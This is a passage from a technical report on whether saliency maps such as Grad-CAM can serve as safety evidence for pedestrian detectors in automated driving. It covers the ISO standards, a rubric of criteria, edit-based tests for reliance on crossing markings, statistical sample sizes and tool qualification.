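Explanations could also help to diagnose failures that the 95% target allows. At 50 km/h and 10 frames per second, a vehicle covers the last 80 metres before a sign in about 58 frames, so a 5% miss rate is about three frames per sign. If the misses are scattered, the decision software can probably tolerate them. But a detector would also average 95% if it found 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never found the twentieth. Saliency maps of the weak candidate boxes for the missed signs might show what those signs have in common, such as a branch across the lettering.

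A project could set a target for its saliency maps based on the decision they support. Suppose engineers use the maps to decide whether the training data needs more pedestrians away from crossings. They would need to know how often the maps fail to show that the detector relies on crossing stripes. They could estimate this by training a detector with a planted shortcut and counting the maps that fail to show it. A target such as "deletion area below 0.10" would be much less useful, because deletion area depends heavily on detection strength.

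### The revision that began in 2026

ISO decided on 10 February 2026 to revise ISO/PAS 8800. Work on a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, continues under a proposal, which ISO received on 3 March, to make it a full International Standard. The proposal to make it a second part of the existing specification has had the status "abandoned" since 16 March.

ISO registered two parts of the new standard as projects in 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is meant to cover definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* is meant to set general requirements. Registration is an early stage, so manufacturers still have to work with the 2024 edition.

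The planned Part 2 will not depend on a particular AI technology or application. Later parts could add detailed requirements for methods such as machine learning, and any requirement about saliency maps would more likely appear there.

Work on two technical reports also began on 2 June 2026. One will show how to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive ISO use cases. The other, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, would be a natural place to discuss measures of faithfulness and stability, but it couldn't make any score compulsory because technical reports don't set requirements.

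### A rubric that gives Grad-CAM a low score

Priyadershi and colleagues asked which kinds of explanation could supply the evidence the standards require. From AMLAS and the three ISO standards, they derived 19 criteria and assigned them to seven stages: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, monitoring during operation and incident investigation. They then judged six methods by the type of output each produces, regardless of its quality.

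One criterion for hazard identification is that an explanation must show a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. A structural causal model satisfies this criterion because its output is a graph with arrows from causes to effects. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result, partly satisfies it because it gives one path at a time. SHAP, which ranks input features by their contribution to a prediction, fails because a ranking does not contain directed paths.

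The last column of the table was calculated for this report using the paper's scale, which gives 2 points for a satisfied criterion and 1 for a partly satisfied one.

| Method | Satisfied | Partial | Failed | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Written reasons from the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
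| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues compared the better of the two causal methods with the best of the other four. With $|C|$ criteria in a stage, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{best causal score} - \text{best other score}}{2|C|}$$

Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at a stage when the gap between the scores of the structural causal model and the best other method is at least 30%. On the four criteria for hazard identification, the structural causal model scored 8 points and the best other method 3, a gap of 5/8, or about 62%. Incident investigation and data management each have a gap of 50%. Causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages. Priyadershi and colleagues consider Grad-CAM admissible only for verification.

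The theory behind the scores is Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. The lowest level concerns association, or what tends to occur together. The next concerns intervention, or what happens when someone changes one thing. The highest concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Knowing only associations is generally not enough to answer questions at the two higher levels.

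Street lighting at crossings shows why. Suppose a detector finds 96% of pedestrians in lit places and 70% in dark ones, whether or not there are stripes. If 80% of crossings but only 30% of other places are lit, it finds 90.8% of pedestrians at crossings and 77.8% elsewhere:

$$P(\text{found}\mid\text{stripes}) - P(\text{found}\mid\text{no stripes}) = 0.908 - 0.778 = 0.13$$

The stripes seem to help, but painting them on a dark road would change nothing. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks an intervention, the effect of the stripes is

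$$P(\text{found}\mid do(\text{stripes})) - P(\text{found}\mid do(\text{no stripes})) = 0$$

### How far the rubric's verdict holds

Priyadershi and colleagues interpret the standards' use of "causal" in Pearl's sense, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. Safety engineers also use the word for a well-reasoned account of how a fault leads to harm. For example, Burton's *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) bases its model on established safety engineering principles and uses it to organise the evidence in a safety case. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 likewise presents its causal model as a way to understand the sources of functional insufficiencies and derive requirements from them.

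On this broader reading, the engineer writes the cause-and-effect chain and supports each link with suitable evidence. No single method has to produce the whole chain, so it matters much less that a saliency map doesn't show cause and effect. This is the main weakness in the case against Grad-CAM. The rubric is still right that a saliency map is not a safety analysis.

Five of the criteria at the three decisive stages are, by the paper's own account, interpretations of the clauses. A rough check is to leave them out:

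- **Hazard identification** keeps two criteria. The structural causal model still gets all 4 points, and the best other method gets at most 3, so the gap could fall to 25%, below the threshold.
- **Incident investigation** keeps three criteria, and the gap is at least 33%.
- **Data management** keeps one criterion, and the gap is at least 50%.

The conclusion about hazard identification therefore might not hold, even though Priyadershi and colleagues consider it the best supported. The other two conclusions would hold, as long as one accepts how the methods were scored.

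The four researchers, who all work at NVIDIA, scored the methods themselves and plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring. NVIDIA also supplied the dataset and the driving model for their experiment. The researchers state that the rubric doesn't depend on any NVIDIA product, and it has no obvious bias towards one, but independent scores would be more convincing.

Grad-CAM was not run, because it didn't suit the architecture of the tested model, so its 14 failures come from reasoning about the kind of output it produces. ODAM and D-RISE would presumably get much the same score, since they also produce image-sized maps. A rubric based only on output type can't distinguish a faithful saliency map from an unfaithful one, or a gradient-based map from one made by masking the image.

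### Changing pixels and changing the weather

An engineer can learn more about the network itself than Priyadershi and colleagues suggest when they place Grad-CAM at the level of association. Engineers can intervene on a network in ways they can't in the world. For example, they can cover the crossing stripes in a recorded image. If the pedestrian's score falls from 0.92 to 0.60, covering the stripes caused the drop in that frame. Street lighting can't explain the drop, because it is the same in both versions of the image.

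D-RISE builds its maps from thousands of such interventions, while a gradient describes the effect of a very small one. Grad-CAM's averaging can make its maps less faithful, but they still show more than associations.

Engineers can't cover up fog the way they can cover a region of the image. Fog lowers the contrast of distant objects more than that of near ones, and it may also change the camera's exposure and how people drive. A saliency map of a foggy frame shows where the remaining evidence for a pedestrian was, but not whether the fog caused a low detection score, because the pedestrian might have been just as hard to detect on a clear day.

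To test how fog affects a detector, an engineer could render fog onto a clear image and compare the detector's scores for the two versions. Because this test only changes pixels, its result applies to real fog only as far as the rendering is realistic. Saliency maps can then suggest which evidence the fog removed, for example if the clear image's map marks a pedestrian's legs and the foggy image's map doesn't. Low sun, rain and a dirty lens need to be tested in the same way.

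In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi and colleagues took 1,996 recorded driving clips and made 39 altered versions of each, using seven types of disturbance such as fog, darkness and motion blur. They compared the planned paths for the clean and altered clips, and this simple intervention revealed an effect for all seven types. The structural causal model they fitted to the same data detected an effect for only three types at a strict statistical threshold and a fourth at a looser one.

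The researchers describe the direct comparison as correlational, but they decided which clips to alter and how. The comparison therefore measures the effect of an intervention on the images, and interpreting it doesn't require a causal graph. The structural causal model got the highest score in the rubric but missed effects that the simpler method found.

Finding the cause of an individual failure was harder. A classifier that used the model's later signals to identify the disturbance was right in 30.4% of cases, slightly below the 30.8% achievable by always guessing the most common type. Among failures that the model's written reasons had not reflected, SHAP ranked the true disturbance in its top five features in 52.9% of cases. In one of these failures, a brightness change had shifted the planned path by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked the brightness change eighth and the causal model identified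 a symptom as the cause.

Priyadershi and colleagues accept that a method that fails their criteria can still help screen for likely causes. Gradient maps suit that role because they are quick to compute.

### Legal duties

ISO standards aren't laws, although a contract or regulation can make them binding. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval from a national authority before it can sell a new vehicle model. Most of the duties that the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets for high-risk AI don't apply directly to AI safety components covered by the type-approval regulations. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency, into account when it writes new type-approval rules. The Act itself therefore doesn't oblige a manufacturer to submit saliency maps for a pedestrian detector.

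## Using saliency maps as evidence for a pedestrian detector

A manufacturer may want saliency maps in its safety case even if it has no legal duty to submit them. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), a paper from the supplier Valeo and the carmaker Volkswagen, lists them among the offline checks of a trained network. Its example is a detector that relies on only part of a pedestrian and therefore misses the person when that part is hidden. An expert reviewing the maps could notice this reliance before the detector is used on the road.

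### What developers have tried

Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues (2021), in *Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps*, looked for errors of this kind in an image classifier for a pedestrian underpass in Helsingborg, Sweden. A fixed camera filmed 90 minutes of video over five days, and the researchers kept one frame per second. They labelled 904 frames as showing a pedestrian, 253 a cyclist, 180 a dog walker and 904 an empty underpass. The classifier assigned each whole image to one of these four classes and drew no bounding boxes. It classified 80% of 110 daytime test images correctly.

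The most useful map came from a night image, although the network had been trained only on daytime images. A pedestrian was visible in the distance, but the network reported a cyclist with 93% confidence, and the Grad-CAM map was bright along the whole kerb. The researchers checked the training images of cyclists and found several with a dark puddle along the kerb. They think the network mistook the sharp shadows at night for water. The map helped them find a specific flaw in the data, but they didn't confirm this explanation by editing out the shadows or retraining without the puddles.

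Borg and colleagues also averaged the maps over the test set, which makes sense here because a fixed camera always shows the same spot at the same pixel. The average was bright in the top right corner and high on the left wall. Nothing in the training images explained this, and they suspect a bias in the data. Grad-CAM itself could also be the cause, since Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that it can mark regions with no effect on the output.

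The automated test in the title was still a proposal. It would fail any image in which the map's bright pixels lie outside the labelled box, as they did for one pedestrian that the network had classified correctly with 98.9% confidence. Such a failure deserves a closer look, but a pass would be weaker evidence, because some maps stop at the edge of the box whichever pixels the detector used. Borg and others later published a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, which *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists among earlier work.

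Inspecting maps one by one takes too long when a detector has made thousands of errors. In a master's thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) for Object Detection Error Analysis in Automated Driving*, Kolb (2025) had the language model Gemini identify what the maps highlighted, then counted these features separately for errors and for correct cases, across five types of error. For example, if the maps highlighted parked cars for 40% of missed pedestrians and 10% of detected ones, their role would be worth investigating.

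A manual check of the conspicuous features found a concrete cause for one type of error, but the maps alone couldn't establish whether or how a feature caused an error. Kolb also trained a second model to imitate the detector's errors and computed maps for it, but the model had too few training examples and memorised them. Gemini could name a plausible object instead of the one under the bright patch. Comparing the detector's errors with correct cases reduces this risk, as long as Gemini makes the same mistakes in both groups.

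*VISLIX* (2025) also groups a detector's errors, but describes the likely causes in sentences. For a bus that the detector reported as a car, the text attributes the error to the bus's shape and size and a car-like structure at its rear. All are plausible, but the text gives no way to tell which of them caused the error. Kolb's counts at least show which features are unusually common among the errors.

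An engineer with limited time also has to choose which false detections to explain. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) distinguishes "ghost detections", which have nothing to do with any pedestrian, from boxes that are the wrong size or misplaced near a real pedestrian. It argues that random false detections disrupt an automated driving system more than extra boxes in a crowd do, so it is sensible to start with ghost detections.

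The evidence does not support replacing the expert's judgment with an automatic comparison between saliency maps and human gaze. Gaze maps did well in the faithfulness tests by Liu and colleagues, but for individual images, a gradient map's similarity to human gaze was a weak indicator of its faithfulness. Similarity had a correlation with the insertion score of 0.18 for YOLO and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN, accounting for about 3% and 1% of the variation, and no significant correlation with the deletion score. The participants were also searching for vehicles, so their gaze is little evidence of how people recognise pedestrians.

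### An argument about the crossing markings

A manufacturer may want to claim that its detector relies on the person and not on the crossing markings. That claim is hard to test, because a detector can make some use of the markings and still find everyone without them. A testable version is that, for pedestrians within 40 metres in daylight, removing the markings makes the detector lose at most 1% of the people it had found. The engineer can support this claim with saliency maps, deletion tests and edited images. Safety engineers call anything that would undermine a claim or its evidence a "defeater", and looking for defeaters early guards against collecting only favourable results.

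**Saliency maps.** The engineer computes an instance-specific map for each pedestrian's raw class score, both at the feature pyramid and inside the backbone. A two-stage detector also needs a map for the score of the region proposal. Suppose the stripes receive 3% of the saliency and an equal area of plain road receives 2%. This supports the claim, but several findings would defeat it:

- The gradient can't reach the stripes at the chosen layer, so their share would be low in any case.
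- A detector with random weights gives the stripes the same share.
- The share changes greatly with the width of the smoothing.

Even if the engineer rules these out, an earlier layer may have passed information about the stripes into the cells covering the person. A dark patch on the map is therefore weak evidence that the detector did not use that part of the image.

**Deletion tests** check whether the maps show which pixels matter to this detector. The engineer compares pedestrians on and off crossings with similar detection strength, removing pixels once in the order the map ranks them and once in random order. If the mean deletion area is 0.12 for the maps and 0.30 for the random order in both groups, the maps find important pixels equally well on and off crossings. The evidence fails if the maps' advantage disappears when the removed pixels are filled in differently, or if there are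 too few pedestrians at some levels of detection strength.

A good deletion score is also weak evidence about whether the detector relies on the stripes. If removing the body already brings the response to zero, a map that wrongly leaves out the stripes scores as well as one that includes them. The deletion test supports using the maps in general, but the engineer has to test the stripes separately.

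To test whether the detector relies on road markings, the engineer runs it on two edited copies of each image. One copy replaces the stripes with asphalt, and the other, a control, repaints an equal area of plain road. If the detector stops detecting nine of 300 pedestrians when the stripes are removed, but only one in the control, the claim that it doesn't rely on the stripes fails, even if the saliency maps don't highlight them.

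If the detector still finds every pedestrian after the stripes are edited out, the engineer has to rule out other explanations. The editing may have left faint traces of the stripes, or the detector may recognise the crossing from its lowered kerb and traffic lights. The sample also excludes pedestrians the detector missed in the original images. Comparing the results with those from real unmarked roads, for pedestrians of similar size, lighting and visibility, would address some of these problems.

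The edited images provide most of the evidence for the claim about the stripes, and the manufacturer could make that claim without any saliency maps. The maps are more useful for finding out what to remove from the images. The engineer thought of the stripes in advance, but nobody in Helsingborg seems to have thought of puddles. The maps therefore fit better in the safety case under a claim that the project has searched for unknown shortcuts than under the claim about the stripes.

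### How many pedestrians the tests need

If the detector loses a share $p$ of pedestrians when the markings disappear, the chance of seeing no loss in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 cases and no loss, the limit is 0.99%, which is just enough for the claim above. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases with no loss. One loss among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the engineer would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further loss, to bring it back to 1%.

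The cases must be independent, and frames from one track are not. At 10 frames per second, 300 frames of one pedestrian cover 30 seconds with the same coat, crossing and light. If the 300 frames show ten people for 30 frames each, counting people instead of frames gives ten cases and a limit of 26%. A common correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent cases the frames are worth:

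$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of frames per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same person. With $\rho = 0.8$, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 12 independent cases, and the limit is about 21%. The simplest solution is to use one frame per person, chosen by a rule that the engineer sets in advance, and to record people in many places. The Helsingborg test images all show the same underpass, so even a perfect result on them would be weak evidence about other underpasses.

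The limit also applies only to the mix of scenes in the sample. If 15 of the 300 pedestrians appear in rain and the detector loses none of them, the limit for rain alone is 18%. If the engineer retrains the detector after a failure, a result without failures on the same images doesn't count as new evidence, because the earlier failure has influenced the new version.

### Requirements that a project can test

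The table below turns the findings on saliency methods into six requirements. It is not a standard, so a manufacturer can't claim conformity with it. It gives no thresholds because they depend on the detector and the decision that the maps support. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise aims at what ISO calls a "project-specific assurance argument", and its subclause 9.5.5 covers threshold design.

| Requirement | Test | Why each project must set its own threshold |
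|---|---|---|
| Instance-specific | Explain each of two neighbouring pedestrians and measure the saliency on the wrong one | Boxes overlap more on a busy shopping street than on a country road |
| Depends on learned weights | Compare maps from the trained detector with maps from a randomised copy, including their deletion scores on the trained detector | The architecture alone produces part of the score, and architectures differ |
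| Faithful | Run deletion tests with several fills and a random order, matched for detection strength; check whether the maps reveal a planted shortcut | Sorting errors into groups tolerates more wrong maps than supporting a safety claim does |
| Stable | Compare maps from slightly noisy copies in which the same candidate box survives | Cameras differ in noise, and some decisions need finer detail than others |
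| Covers missed objects | Explain the best candidate for each missed pedestrian, then count how many the detector finds when only the most salient regions are visible | Speed, distance and tracking software determine which misses are dangerous |
| Fast enough | Time the whole process on the intended computer, including the detector's own run | Overnight analysis allows minutes per image, but use in a moving vehicle allows milliseconds |

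*LFA* (2026) describes a monitor that learns to recognise frames in which a detector has failed. In training, a frame counts as an error if even one labelled object has no detection of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5. Earlier monitors learned from mean average precision, which can mask a single missed object because it averages over classes. A project can apply *LFA*'s rule to choose the misses it needs to explain.

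*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) shows why the importance of a missed detection depends on the vehicle. In its example, the detector misses a stopped car ahead in nine consecutive frames, and the tracker loses the car. Five more misses lead to a crash. A single missed frame does no harm with this tracker, so the project might require explanations only for longer runs of misses. A vehicle with a different tracker or braking distance would need a different threshold.

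### If the program that makes the maps is wrong

Suppose a software update makes the saliency program ignore the padding around the camera image, so that every map shifts by a few cells. The maps still look convincing, so when the engineer sees no saliency on the crossing stripes, they decide not to collect more images of people away from crossings. The detector then goes into production still relying on the stripes to detect pedestrians.

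ISO 26262 covers mistakes like this in Part 8, Clause 11, on confidence in software tools. As *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains, engineers rate the impact a tool's errors could have and how likely the project is to detect them. The two ratings set a tool confidence level from 1 to 3, and levels 2 and 3 call for qualification of the tool. *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) warns that several machine-learning tools could be rated level 2 or 3 because other checks rarely reveal their errors. Errors in a saliency program are especially hard to detect because there is no correct map to compare with its output. Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 also covers tools, with separate subclauses for AI development frameworks and for other tools that support the safety life cycle.

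The rating depends on how the project uses the maps. If engineers remove the markings from test images regardless of what the maps show, a wrong map can't hide the detector's reliance on them. It could still hide a shortcut nobody had thought of, so the tool still has some impact. If engineers close an investigation based on the maps alone, a mistake would probably go unnoticed, and the tool would need the strictest treatment.

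*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* treats the tool as a black box and qualifies it on a set of test cases. For a saliency program, these cases need known answers. They could include a tiny network whose gradients an engineer can calculate by hand, a classifier built so that one strip of the image can't affect its output, and a detector with a planted shortcut. Rerunning the cases after every update would catch shifted maps.

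Buying the program from a supplier doesn't transfer this duty, though the supplier can help by providing test reports and other documents. According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021), the tool's user is fully responsible for its qualification, which is valid only for a specific application. A program qualified for YOLO would therefore need new tests for DETR. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the claim about machine-learning tools as a separate part of the safety case, and the tests of the saliency program would belong there.

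Qualification mainly finds programming errors. Even a correct implementation of Grad-CAM averages the gradients across positions and loses their locations, so the project also has to show that the method suits its detector. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts the need to troubleshoot both the model and its explanation as a reason to avoid separate explanations altogether, and recommends models that people can interpret directly.

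### Where the detector looked, and why

Rudin also objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog. She criticises researchers who show only the map for the correct class, because readers then can't see that the map for a wrong class would look just as convincing.

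Correct and false detections can have similar saliency maps, as with a real pedestrian and a person printed on the side of a bus. Computing maps for several classes helps somewhat, because if the pedestrian and cyclist maps are identical, neither explains why the detector chose one class over the other.

*The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* makes a related argument against the philosopher Sullivan, who holds that saliency maps can help establish whether a model works properly. A gradient map describes a linear approximation of the model around a single image, but a judgment about the model concerns its behaviour on many images. Testing on hundreds of pedestrians partly answers this objection but doesn't show what the detector did with the marked regions.

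The objection matters more for the bus than for the claim about the crossing. At the crossing, the engineer mainly wants to know whether the evidence came from the person or the stripes. With the bus, the engineer already knows the location and needs to find out which features made the detector mistake the printed person for a real one.

Concept-based methods try to supply this information. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, present L-CRP, which adapts the approach of *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) to detectors. The method starts with a detection's class score and passes it back through the network as "relevance". Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions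 $z_{ij}$, whose sum is $z_j$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

If a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two inputs, those inputs get relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. L-CRP treats each channel of a layer as one concept. To map a concept, it passes back only the relevance in that channel. It also shows crops from the dataset images in which the channel was most relevant, so a person can recognise what the channel responds to. For a pedestrian, the engineer might see that a "legs" channel supplied 60% of the relevance and a "stripes" channel 25%.

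Dreyer and colleagues also calculated a context score for each concept, the average share of its positive relevance that lies outside the object's box. In a YOLOv6 detector trained on COCO, they found background concepts for "person" that corresponded to scenes with kites, horses, beaches and splashing water. To check the scores, they altered the backgrounds and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. The correlation between the context scores and these changes was 0.55 to 0.80 in four networks.

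One of their examples resembles the test with the crossing markings. The detector's evidence for a frisbee included concepts for dogs, and when the researchers painted the dog out of the image, the detector missed the frisbee. But in images with both a dog and a frisbee, switching off the dog concepts lowered the raw frisbee score by only about 6% on average. A single dramatic case can therefore make a detector seem more dependent on context than it generally is.

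Surfboard detections depended more on person concepts than person detections did on surfboard concepts. Dreyer and colleagues expected this, because 97% of the surfboards in the training data appear with a person, but only 5% of the people appear with a surfboard. For the crossing, this suggests counting how many of the pedestrians in the training images are on marked crossings, a simple check that can be done before anyone computes a map.

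L-CRP only partly addresses Rudin's objection. A person still has to interpret each channel, and one channel can respond to different things. Dreyer and colleagues found a channel for wave-like textures that responded to water around boats, blankets on beds and birds' feathers. A channel that an engineer labels "stripes" might also respond to railings or kerbs. The method shows what kind of feature contributed and where, but not how the detector combined it with other features.

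### Whether maps help people find errors

Even a faithful map is useful only if its readers draw the right conclusions from it. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared people's performance with and without them. Maps improved performance in 55% of these 47 studies, made no difference in 70% and worsened it in 30%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some studies found different effects in different conditions.

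The evidence for a benefit was most consistent when people had to find a model's biases, which is what the engineer at the crossing wants to do. Maps made participants more likely to notice that a model relied on the wrong features and less likely to recommend it. Yet participants in two of the studies didn't fully reject the biased model. Some professional developers who were interviewed had stopped searching after finding one apparent problem in a few examples.

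Maps can also make people overconfident. When a map highlights an informative part of the image, people tend to infer that the model is right. Several studies found that maps increased agreement with the model without making people more accurate. In one, people became more likely to accept predictions the model was unsure about and less likely to accept confident ones. An assessor who sees a bright patch on a pedestrian could be reassured in the same way.

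Predicting a model's errors seems to be especially hard. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps correctly predicted an image classifier's results in 60.7% of cases. When the classifier made an error, they did worse than chance, with 46.9% correct for false positives and 36.7% for false negatives. These participants were not experts, and of the studies in Müller's review, at least 62% included laypeople and only about 6% included AI experts. The results may therefore not apply to trained safety engineers.

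A project can measure how well its reviewers recognise a shortcut from saliency maps. It could mix maps from the normal detector with maps from a copy trained to rely on stripes, and ask reviewers to judge from each map whether the detector has the shortcut. Suppose they recognise it in 60% of the maps from the altered copy and wrongly suspect it in 30% of the maps from the normal detector. They would then find nothing suspicious in 40% of the altered copy's maps and 70% of the normal detector's. If an engineer initially put the probability of a shortcut at 50%, a reviewer finding nothing suspicious in one map would lower it only to 36%.
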